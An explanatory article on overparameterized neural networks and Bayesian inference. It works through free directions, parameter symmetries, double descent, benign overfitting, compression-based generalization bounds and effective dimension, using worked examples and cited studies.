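# Overparameterized neural networks and Bayesian posterior inference

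## What are parameters, degrees of freedom and a Bayesian posterior?

An overparameterized neural network has more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than there are outputs for it to match in training. Many parameter settings fit the training data equally well, and ordinary training returns one of them. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every setting, so it must divide probability among those that fit equally well. Bayesian deep learning, which applies this method to neural networks, has been less successful than deep learning in general. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani et al., 2024) attributes part of this gap to how the field's standard approximations handle different parameter settings that produce the same outputs.

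### Counting weights against outputs

A neural network is a function f(x, w), where x is an input, such as the pixels of an image, and w is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called a bias (which counts as a weight here), and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Two common activations are ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Training adjusts w but doesn't change how the units are arranged.

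A network with one input, one output and five layers of twenty units between them (the "hidden" layers) has 1,741 parameters. The first hidden layer has 20 weights and 20 biases, each of the next four has 400 weights and 20 biases, and the output unit has 20 weights and one bias. If the task is to draw a curve through four points, there are four training outputs to match. When a network has several outputs, each one counts separately, so 50,000 training images with ten class scores each give 500,000 training outputs.

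Roy and colleagues write the comparison as D ≫ NO, for D weights, N training examples and O outputs per example, but D > NO is enough for what follows. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, instead use "overparameterized" to mean that a network has more hidden units than the underlying function needs. A small network with three spare hidden units and a million training examples is overparameterized in their sense but does not satisfy D > NO.

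A quadratic shows the same surplus on a scale where everything can be worked out by hand. Let f(x, w) = w₁x² + w₂x + w₃, with three weights, and let the training data be the two points (0,0) and (1,1). The first point forces w₃ = 0 and the second forces w₁ + w₂ = 1. Writing c for w₁, the solutions are w = (c, 1−c, 0), and the curves are

x + c·x(x−1).

The product x(x−1) is zero at both training inputs, so the curve passes through both points whatever c is. With c = 0 it is a straight line, with c = 1 it is the parabola x², and with c = −1 it is 2x − x². Three weights less two independent conditions leave one degree of freedom. All of these curves interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly, but they disagree about everything else. At x = 2 the prediction is 2 + 2c, which for those three curves comes to 2, 4 and 0. (Large networks often predict well in spite of having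 far more freedom than this.)

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference begins with a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The likelihood p(data | w) is the probability of the observed outputs supposing that w is correct. If the observations carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a curve passing close to the training points has a high likelihood, and one that misses them by many multiples of σ has almost none. Bayes' rule combines the two:

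p(w | data) = p(data | w) · p(w) / p(data).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the updated distribution over weights. The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w and only makes the posterior's total probability equal one.

Predicting the output y′ at a new input x′ then means averaging over the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, data) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | data) dw.

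This is the predictive distribution. You can picture it as drawing many weight settings from the posterior, running the network with each, and collecting the outputs. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, neither this integral nor the denominator in Bayes' rule has a workable formula for a neural network, so in practice people average over an approximation to the posterior.

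Most training skips the averaging and looks for the single w with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Suppose the prior makes each weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Taking minus the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns the product into a sum:

−log p(w | data) = (1/2σ²) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + (1/2τ²) ‖w‖² + constant,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the familiar squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights, which practitioners know as L2 regularization or weight decay, because its effect in gradient descent is to shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the penalty is λ‖w‖² and the first term stays as written, then λ = 1/(2τ²), the conversion that Kobialka and colleagues use. A narrow prior is strong weight decay. Other priors give other penalties: Arbel and colleagues list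 the Laplace distribution, which leads to a penalty on absolute values, and the flat prior, which leads to no penalty at all. They add that a MAP estimate is not Bayesian in itself, since nothing has been averaged.

In the quadratic, with negligible noise, weight decay selects the interpolating curve with the smallest c² + (1−c)². The minimum is at c = ½, which gives the curve (x² + x)/2 and a prediction of 3 at x = 2. If the prior on w₁ instead has a tenth of the standard deviation of the priors on the other weights, the quantity to minimize becomes 100c² + (1−c)². The minimum moves to c = 1/101, and the prediction falls to about 2.02. Both curves fit the same data equally well.

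### Free and determined directions

Solving for the interpolating weights by hand is impossible with 1,741 weights, and even with far fewer. The general tool is the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row for each training output and one column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that weight. In the quadratic, the output at x = 0 is w₃ and the output at x = 1 is w₁ + w₂ + w₃, so the rows of J are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1).

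A small change v in the weights changes the training outputs by Jv. For v = (1, −1, 0), both entries of Jv are zero. This is the free direction of the quadratic, and moving along it is the same as raising c. In general, the free directions are those with Jv = 0, which make up the null space of J. The determined directions are perpendicular to the free ones. Here they form the plane containing (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and moving along any of them changes at least one training output. Since J has NO rows, it can determine at most NO directions. An overparameterized network therefore has at least D − NO free directions, and the 1,741-weight network with four training points has at least 1,737.

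The Jacobian separates free from determined. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN matrix, also measures how strongly the data constrain each determined direction. It is JᵀHJ, where H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the network's outputs. For Gaussian noise of unit variance H is the identity, and the GGN matrix is simply JᵀJ. The number vᵀJᵀJv is then the total squared change in the training outputs after a step v. For the quadratic, JᵀJ has the rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and its eigenvalues are about 3.41, 0.59 and 0:

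| Direction of a step of length 1 | Total squared change in the two training outputs |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, √2) | 3.41 |
| (1, 1, −√2) | 0.59 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 |

So the data constrain the weights about six times more strongly in the first direction than in the second, as measured by curvature, and not at all in the third.

The quadratic is curved in x but linear in its weights, so its Jacobian is the same at every w, and a step of any length along the free direction doesn't change the training outputs. In a network, J changes with w, and a free direction is free only to first order. Roy and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit, w₁·ReLU(w₂x). At w = (2, 3) it computes 6x for positive x and zero for negative x. The free direction there is (2, −3), which raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same percentage. A 10% step changes the product of the weights from 6 to 2.2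 × 2.7 = 5.94, but a 100% step gives the weights (4, 0), and the output is zero everywhere. The product changes because the weights that keep it at 6 lie on a hyperbola, and the free direction only follows the tangent line at (2, 3).

### Two kinds of redundancy

Moving along this unit's free direction, for example from weights (2, 3) to (6, 1), leaves its function unchanged at every input. Such a change is called a symmetry, and the likelihood is the same for both pairs of weights however much data we collect. The free direction in the quadratic is not a symmetry. Changing c preserves the outputs at the training points but changes the predictions elsewhere, so one more training point at x = 2 would determine c.

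*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), makes the same distinction. It defines a functional symmetry as a transformation that preserves the network's output for all inputs, and a data-dependent symmetry as one that preserves it on a given batch. Every functional symmetry is also data-dependent, but not vice versa.

The literature often doesn't distinguish between the two. Roy and colleagues define a "reparameterization" relative to a set of inputs, and describe the whole null space of the training Jacobian as directions of reparameterization. By this definition, the line x and the parabola x² are reparameterizations of each other when the training inputs are 0 and 1, even though they differ by 2 at x = 2. This is harmless in an argument about how well a posterior fits the training data, which is where Roy and colleagues mainly use it. It can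 mislead when the question is about new inputs, because the difference between the curves there is exactly the uncertainty that a Bayesian prediction should include.

Symmetries, by contrast, produce uncertainty about the weights that does not affect the predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives the example of a posterior that puts equal probability on every reordering of one network's hidden units. The individual weights vary a great deal between draws, but the output at any input has zero variance. The paper notes that even with unlimited data, the prior still influences the posterior along directions that leave the output unchanged. A large spread in the weights is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network's predictions are uncertain.

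### A catalogue of symmetries

Most symmetries come from simple properties of the activation. A hidden unit contributes a·σ(u·x + b) to the next layer, where u holds its incoming weights, b is its bias, a holds its outgoing weights and σ is the activation. The next layer adds up these contributions in any order, so two units can trade places if all their weights and biases move with them. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of u, b and a together leaves a tanh unit's contribution unchanged. Because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for positive α, multiplying u and b by α and dividing a by α does the same for a ReLU unit. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out both the reordering and the rescaling with biases included. The table adds others from the survey by Zhao and colleagues, and one that Rügamer analyses.

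| Where it arises | Change that leaves the function the same | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units sharing an activation | Swap two units with all their weights | Discrete |
| Tanh unit | Flip the signs of u, b and a | Discrete |
| ReLU unit | Multiply u and b by α > 0, divide a by α | Continuous |
| Two successive linear layers, W₂W₁ | Replace W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂g⁻¹, for any invertible matrix g | Continuous |
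| Batch normalization (which standardizes a unit's values over a batch of examples) | Multiply the unit's incoming weights by α > 0 | Continuous |
| Softmax output (which turns class scores into probabilities) | Add the same vector to the weights of every class | Continuous |
| Attention head in a transformer | Multiply the query matrix by g⁻¹ and the key matrix by gᵀ | Continuous |
| Several attention heads | Swap two heads with all their matrices | Discrete |
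| Spare ReLU units | Split one unit into several that share its work | Continuous |

The last row requires spare capacity. For example, a ReLU unit with outgoing weight 6 can be replaced by two units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 2 and 4, or any other pair that adds up to 6, without changing the network's output.

Discrete and continuous symmetries affect the posterior differently. A discrete symmetry creates separate copies of each solution. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011), a layer of N tanh units has 2ᴺ·N! equivalent arrangements, or about 3.7 billion for ten units. The copies have the same sum of squared weights, so a Gaussian prior with a single variance gives them the same density. The Jacobian at one copy contains no information about the others, because no small step leads from one copy to another. A continuous symmetry does appear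 in the Jacobian, as a free direction that remains however large the training set grows. An attention head whose queries and keys have 64 dimensions typically has 64² = 4,096 such directions from its query and key matrices alone.

The activation determines whether a list like this is complete. Zhao and colleagues report that, for tanh networks, mathematicians have proved under certain conditions that two networks computing the same function can differ only by swaps and sign flips. ReLU networks can have other, hidden symmetries. For example, the unit ReLU(w₁x + w₂) outputs zero at every input for both w = (0, 0) and w = (0, −1), but no swap or rescaling turns one into the other.

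If the 1,741-weight network uses tanh units, its only symmetries are, in general, swaps and sign flips. These are discrete, so none of the 1,737 or more free directions comes from a symmetry. Moving along any of them changes the curve somewhere away from the four training points, just as changing c does in the quadratic. In a ReLU network, it is harder to separate the directions that change the curve from those that don't, because some free directions come from rescaling and an unknown number come from hidden symmetries.

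### Probability along the free directions

A posterior has to spread probability along the free directions, but the training outputs are constant along them, so the likelihood can't determine how. Arbel and colleagues note that statisticians accept a flat prior, which treats every weight setting alike, as long as the resulting posterior has a finite total probability. With a flat prior in the quadratic, every c from minus infinity to infinity would be equally probable, so the total would be infinite. No constant could rescale it to one, and there would be no predictive distribution at x = 2.

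So the prior must favour some values of c over others, and the predictions depend on which values it favours. If it keeps c within about 0.1 of ½, the predictions at x = 2 run from 2.8 to 3.2. If it lets c differ from ½ by up to 10, they run from −17 to 23. Both posteriors fit the training data perfectly, and repeating the measurements at x = 0 and x = 1 would narrow neither range. The tanh network requires the same choice in at least 1,737 directions, and the usual Gaussian prior sets them all with the single number τ.

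## Why can a model with more parameters than observations predict well?

With just one surplus weight, the quadratic could fit the data perfectly and still predict any value at x = 2. Classical statistics gives a general reason to expect a network with a million surplus weights to do far worse.

### Bias and variance

Suppose we drew many training sets from the same source and fit the same kind of model to each. The models' predictions at a new input would differ. The variance of these predictions measures their spread, and their bias is the distance between their average and the correct value. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus any noise that no model could predict.

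A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias and low variance. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points has low bias, but it fits the measurement errors too, so its variance is high. Adding parameters should therefore reduce the error at first and then raise it, in a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes the usual corollary from a standard textbook: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

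### Networks that memorize random labels

Image classifiers break this rule routinely. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how badly with a simple experiment. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the training settings the same. These are their results without weight decay or any other explicit regularization:

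| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Training accuracy was above 99.8% in all six runs. With 500,000 training outputs, all three networks are overparameterized in the sense used here. Each network memorized 50,000 labels that had nothing to do with the pictures. Yet when the same network fitted the correct labels just as closely, it classified new pictures far better than chance.

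The experiment rules out explanations based only on the model's flexibility. Learning theorists traditionally used flexibility to bound the gap between training and test error. One measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is how well the model can fit random labels. The Inception network is equally flexible in both runs, but the gap is about 14 percentage points in one and 90 in the other. A bound that depends only on flexibility must cover the larger gap, so it can't explain why the other gap is so much smaller.

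Explicit regularization doesn't explain this accuracy either. Adding only weight decay raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. Regularization mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 77.84% there with all its regularizers and 59.80% with none, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all the training labels, and the test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. So a network can memorize many wrong answers and still learn the pattern in the rest. The table also shows that the number of weights is a poor predictor of test accuracy, since the fully connected network has the most weights and predicts worst by a wide margin.

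### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues gradually varied the number of parameters. Their simplest model was a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusted only the output weights. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. As the number of hidden features grew, the test error first fell and then rose, following the classical U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could first fit every image, and there the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. The model predicted best in the limit of infinitely many features.

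This curve is called double descent. Training all the weights of a two-layer network on 4,000 MNIST images produced a curve of the same shape. The threshold was near 40,000 weights, or one for each of the ten outputs per training image, and a network reaches that size with only about 50 hidden units.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, repeated the exercise with modern networks. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet18, a standard image network, at many widths for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Test error peaked when the network was just wide enough to fit the training set, then fell as width increased further. Because a network's ability to fit the data also depends on how long it is trained, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training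 error. The peak occurs where this number is close to N.

They observed two odd consequences of this. The test error of a single large network can fall, rise and fall again during training. More data can also hurt. At some model sizes, a translation network trained on 18,000 samples did worse than one trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset had moved the peak in test error to those sizes.

The peak is less common than the early papers suggested. Without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues found only a plateau for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, though they did find a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), two-layer networks trained on 4,000 correctly labelled MNIST images improved steadily with width, without a peak. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that the peak is not a general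 feature of deep learning, but that larger models consistently had lower test error. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that early stopping is expected to remove the peak, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find one. The peak matters less here than the fact that larger networks keep improving beyond it, although they already fit the training data.

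### The solution that gradient descent picks

Linear regression is simple enough to show how this can happen. The prediction is f(x, w) = x·w, where the entries of x are called features and each has its own weight. Stacking the training inputs as rows gives a matrix X, which is also the Jacobian. Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

w ← w + t·Xᵀ(y − Xw),

where y holds the training outputs and t is a small step size. Whatever the errors y − Xw are, multiplying them by Xᵀ produces a combination of the rows of X, and these rows lie in the determined directions. If the weights start at zero, they never acquire a component along a free direction.

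Every other interpolating solution is this one plus a step along the free directions. That step is perpendicular to this solution, so by Pythagoras it makes the weights longer. Gradient descent from zero therefore arrives at the minimum-norm solution, the interpolating weights with the smallest ‖w‖. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves this for any step size up to one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

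In the quadratic, the rows of X are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Every combination of them has w₁ = w₂, and the data require w₁ + w₂ = 1, so gradient descent from zero ends at c = ½ and predicts 3 at x = 2. Weight decay selected the same curve when all three weights had the same prior. If the weights start at (1, −1, 0) instead, training does not change that component, so it ends at (1.5, −0.5, 0) and predicts 5 at x = 2.

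Belkin and colleagues illustrate why small weights would predict well by fitting ten points with a sum of random ReLU features, choosing the minimum-norm solution each time. Increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm (scaled to allow for the number of features) from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve visibly smoother. With more features available, smaller weights can fit the same points.

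But a small norm is meaningful only for a given set of features. Zhang and colleagues solved for the minimum-norm fit to MNIST directly and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

### When surplus parameters hurt

Hastie and colleagues worked out exactly how well the minimum-norm solution predicts in a clean special case. The true outputs are x·w* plus noise of variance σ², and the features are isotropic: independent, with mean zero and variance one. Let r² = ‖w*‖² be the strength of the signal and γ = D/N the number of weights per observation. The risk is the expected squared distance between the prediction and the noise-free output at a new input. As D and N grow with γ fixed, it approaches

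σ²·γ/(1−γ) for γ < 1,

r²·(1−1/γ) + σ²/(γ−1) for γ > 1.

The term with r² is squared bias. The N training inputs span only N of the D directions, so the minimum-norm solution keeps on average a fraction N/D = 1/γ of the squared length of w* and loses the rest. The terms with σ² are variance. With σ² = 1 and r² = 5 the formula gives:

| γ | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
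| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

This is double descent without a neural network. Near γ = 1, the model has barely enough weights to fit the data, and the few solutions are very sensitive to noise. A line through two points at x = 1 and x = 1.1 has the same problem. An error of 0.1 in the second output changes the slope by 1 and the prediction at x = 3 by 2. With more features than observations, the fit spreads over many small weights and the variance drops.

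The second descent lowers the risk to 3.47 at best, at a ratio of about 1.8, which is more than three times the risk at γ = 0.5. At γ = 10, the model does only slightly better than predicting zero everywhere, which would have a risk of 5. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ σ²), no overparameterized ratio beats predicting zero. For these features, a well-tuned weight penalty beats interpolation at every ratio.

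Hastie and colleagues then considered features that are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, which determine the output. Here an extra feature doesn't dilute the signal, because it is another reading of the same variables. For natural settings, the risk falls throughout the overparameterized range and is lowest as γ goes to infinity. With very many features, the best penalty shrinks to zero, so interpolation no longer hurts prediction. The extra parameters helped because of how the features vary together, which the parameter count doesn't capture.

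### Where the noise goes

Benign overfitting is the case in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined which features allow it for minimum-norm regression. Their condition concerns the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances of the data along perpendicular directions. They use two ways to count the directions left after the first k:

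r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …).

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both simply give their number. If a few of them dominate, both are small. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k exceeds a constant multiple of N. Up to constant factors, the noise in the training outputs adds

σ²·(k*/N + N/R_{k*})

to the risk. Benign overfitting requires both fractions to be small. It also requires r₀ to be small compared with N, or the model may lose the signal.

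Suppose there are N = 1,000 observations, ten features of variance 1, and 100,000 further features of variance 0.0001. The large variances sum to 10 and so do the small ones, so r₀ = 20, much less than N. After the first ten directions, r₁₀ = 10/0.0001 = 100,000. So k* = 10 if the unspecified constant is below 100, and the two fractions, 10/1,000 and 1,000/100,000, both equal 0.01.

The model in this example can fit every training error exactly with little effect on new predictions, because it stores the errors in directions nearly perpendicular to new inputs. Restricted to the 100,000 weak features, each training input is a vector with squared length of about 10, nearly perpendicular to all the others. To fit an error e in one output, the model adds e/10 times that input's vector to its weights. The inner product of this vector with a new input's weak features is typically about 0.03 in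 size, so the prediction moves by about 0.003e. A thousand such changes with random signs combine to about 0.1σ, and squaring this gives the N/R term, 0.01σ².

Small changes to the spectrum can prevent this. If all 100,010 features have the same variance, r₀ is a hundred times N, and most of the signal is lost, as in the isotropic case at large γ. If each eigenvalue is half the previous one, r_k is 2 for every k. The tail is then too narrow to absorb the noise, however many features there are, and the risk stays above a fixed fraction of σ². A fixed, infinite list of eigenvalues works only if they decay just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Many more spectra work if the number of features is finite but grows faster than N. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the size of the weights is measured by a norm other than ‖w‖, such as the sum of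 absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

### The optimizer or the architecture?

These results apply to a neural network if its weights hardly change during training, because the network is then almost linear in those weights and the columns of its Jacobian act as fixed features. Hastie and colleagues stress that the results cover only this "lazy" training. Networks usually change their features as they learn, and no comparable formula exists for that case. Researchers agree that something must favour interpolating solutions that predict well over those that predict badly, but they disagree about what it is.

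One possible explanation is the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues suggested that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, implicitly regularizes a network, much as it selects the minimum-norm solution in linear regression. Theorists have since proved related biases, such as toward low-rank solutions or wide margins between classes, for particular combinations of model and loss. However, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites two experiments as evidence against the optimizer being the main cause. In one, large image networks trained by gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as those trained by the stochastic version. In the other, researchers drew weights at random until they found some with low training loss, and the resulting networks were competitive with trained ones.

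The other candidate is the architecture, through the share of weight space that each function occupies. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn the guess-and-check experiment into a theorem. Take a ReLU network of width W and depth D_L, with every weight confined to a fixed interval, and draw its weights uniformly from all the settings that fit the training data. In Bayesian terms this is a draw from the posterior with a flat prior on bounded weights. Suppose that some much smaller network, of width w_s and depth d_s, would explain the data. Then the probability of a wrong prediction at a new input is at most of order

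w_s·d_s·W·D_L / N,

leaving out logarithms and constants. The reason is that the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways. Together these copies and their near neighbours take up far more volume than the interpolating settings that predict badly.

With W = 1,000, D_L = 10, w_s = 5 and d_s = 3, the numerator is 150,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. So the bound can be informative with far fewer observations than weights. But if a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the corresponding bound is of order W·ε. At width 1,000, this is informative only when fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong, which is far less noise than Zhang and colleagues' networks tolerated.

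This mechanism needs a nonlinear network. In the quadratic, a uniform draw from the interpolating weights between −10 and 10 makes every c from −9 to 10 equally likely, because the solutions form a straight line and segments of equal length have equal volume. Only the starting point of gradient descent or an uneven prior can favour a sensible curve in that case. A deep network could benefit from both the optimizer and the architecture, and the guess-and-check results show only that the optimizer's contribution isn't always necessary.

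### Bounds that don't count parameters

More broadly, Wilson argues that none of this was ever mysterious or special to neural networks. The recipe is a flexible model with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions that doesn't exclude the others. One example is a polynomial of order 15 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. In tests on data of varying size and complexity, it did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of order 15. The narrow prior on w₁ in the previous section worked the same way when it pulled the prediction at x = 2 down to 2.02, close to the straight line. Wilson also reproduces the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places its prior directly on functions.

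The formal side of the argument is a bound that goes back decades. Before seeing the data, assign a probability P(h) to every function h in a countable collection. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ].

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. A natural choice is to assign a probability of about 2⁻ᵇ to a function whose compressed file has b bits. For 50,000 training images, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, the bound on test error is then 24% for a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes. Storing Inception's 1,649,402 weights at 32 bits each gives a bound of about 1,900%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

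In the random-label experiment, the bound can also be much lower for correct labels than for random ones. Anyone with the pictures and the network can recover the 50,000 random labels, so the compressed network needs about 166,000 bits on average, and the bound comes to 107%. Correct labels have structure, and a network that uses it can compress to a much smaller file.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution over functions. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence between that distribution and the prior, which is smaller when many weight settings do equally well. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who computed a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights. This bound is higher than the error of good networks but far below the 90% error of random guessing. Wilson also cites measurements in which larger networks, once trained,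 could be stored in less memory than smaller ones, and calls the reason for this an open question.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that explanations of this type are incomplete. Classical theory proves that a small class of models generalizes. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting this simplicity to good prediction. A model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of encoding can make a short description long.

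Wilson's bound doesn't really answer the objection. It guarantees that a function with high prior probability and a good fit will predict well, but not that such a function exists for a given dataset or that training will find it. The bound holds for any prior P fixed in advance, including one that gives high probability to a bizarre and complicated function. The evidence that real images suit the functions that networks are biased towards is empirical. Wilson has shown that the success of large networks is compatible with old theory, which is more than Zhang and colleagues expected, but the old theory did not predict that success.

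### Which networks are overparameterized today?

Many of the largest neural networks do not have more parameters than observations. Wilson remarks that language models are "in many cases not overparametrized". In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or twenty tokens per parameter. The model also produces a score for every entry in its vocabulary at each token, so the number of training outputs is tens of thousands of times larger than the number of tokens.

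Image models can have more or fewer weights than they need to fit their training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues estimate that matching every output on ImageNet, with about a million examples and a thousand classes, may take a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks have. They suggest that the classical U-curve describes such networks better. But a classifier only needs to give the correct class the highest score, which is much easier than matching a thousand numbers for each image. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network, with only tens of millions of weights, memorized 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

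Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a small specialized dataset, often does fall in the strict regime. Suppose we adjust all the weights of a seven-billion-weight model to sort 10,000 texts into two classes. The model produces two outputs per text, or 20,000 in total, which leaves at least 6.99 billion free directions. If the 10,000 examples are instead replies of 500 tokens each, whether the model is in the strict regime depends on whether we count tokens or scores. The five million tokens are far fewer than the weights, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 the model produces 250 billion scores, which exceeds the number of weights.

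Where D is smaller than NO, counting no longer guarantees any free directions, though those that come from continuous symmetries remain.

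## How many degrees of freedom do the data determine?

The number of determined directions is the rank of the Jacobian, which can't exceed NO. Rank is a crude count because it treats a direction as fully determined even if a long step along it barely changes the training outputs, which makes it nearly free in practice. Two finer counts in common use are the effective dimension, which uses the curvature of the loss at one weight setting, and the learning coefficient, which uses the volume of weight space that fits the training data almost perfectly.

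### Effective dimension

Take a model that is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. Let α = 1/τ² be the prior precision, or one over the prior variance, and let λ be the eigenvalue of the GGN matrix in some direction (no longer the weight-decay penalty). Before any data arrive, the variance of the weights along this direction is 1/α. Precisions add, so afterwards it is 1/(λ+α). The data have removed the fraction

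1 − α/(λ+α) = λ/(λ+α)

of the prior variance. This is zero for a free direction, a half when λ = α, and close to one when λ is much larger than α. The effective dimension is the sum of these fractions over all D eigenvalues:

N_eff = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ+α).

David MacKay applied this count to Bayesian neural networks in 1992. Maddox, Benton and Wilson revived it for modern networks in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020).

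Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and its GGN matrix has eigenvalues 1000, 10 and 0.1, with the other 997 equal to zero. The rank is 3. The effective dimension depends on the prior:

| Prior precision α | From λ = 1000 | From λ = 10 | From λ = 0.1 | From 997 zeros | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

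The data determine about two directions at α = 1, and adding a million more free weights would not change that. A narrower prior lowers the number of directions because it leaves less for the data to determine.

The effective dimension also depends on measurement noise. In the quadratic with two training points, the two nonzero eigenvalues are 3.41 and 0.59 for noise of unit variance, which gives an effective dimension of 1.14 at α = 1. Cutting the noise standard deviation to 0.1 multiplies both eigenvalues by 100 and raises the effective dimension to 1.98, close to its upper limit of 2.

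### Does it track test error?

Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of various widths on CIFAR-100 and reproduced double descent in the test loss. They computed each network's effective dimension from the 100 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With squared error, the Hessian equals the GGN matrix wherever the network fits every example exactly. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set, adding width lowered both the effective dimension and the test loss.

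They compared this with other measures across the networks whose training loss was below 0.1:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| PAC-Bayes sharpness | −0.84 | −0.74 |

To get the path-norm, you square every weight, feed in an input of all ones, add up the outputs and take the square root. PAC-Bayes sharpness is high when small random changes to the weights raise the training error. The sharpness measure changed in the wrong direction here, partly because a random change of fixed size per weight adds up to a larger total change in a wider network.

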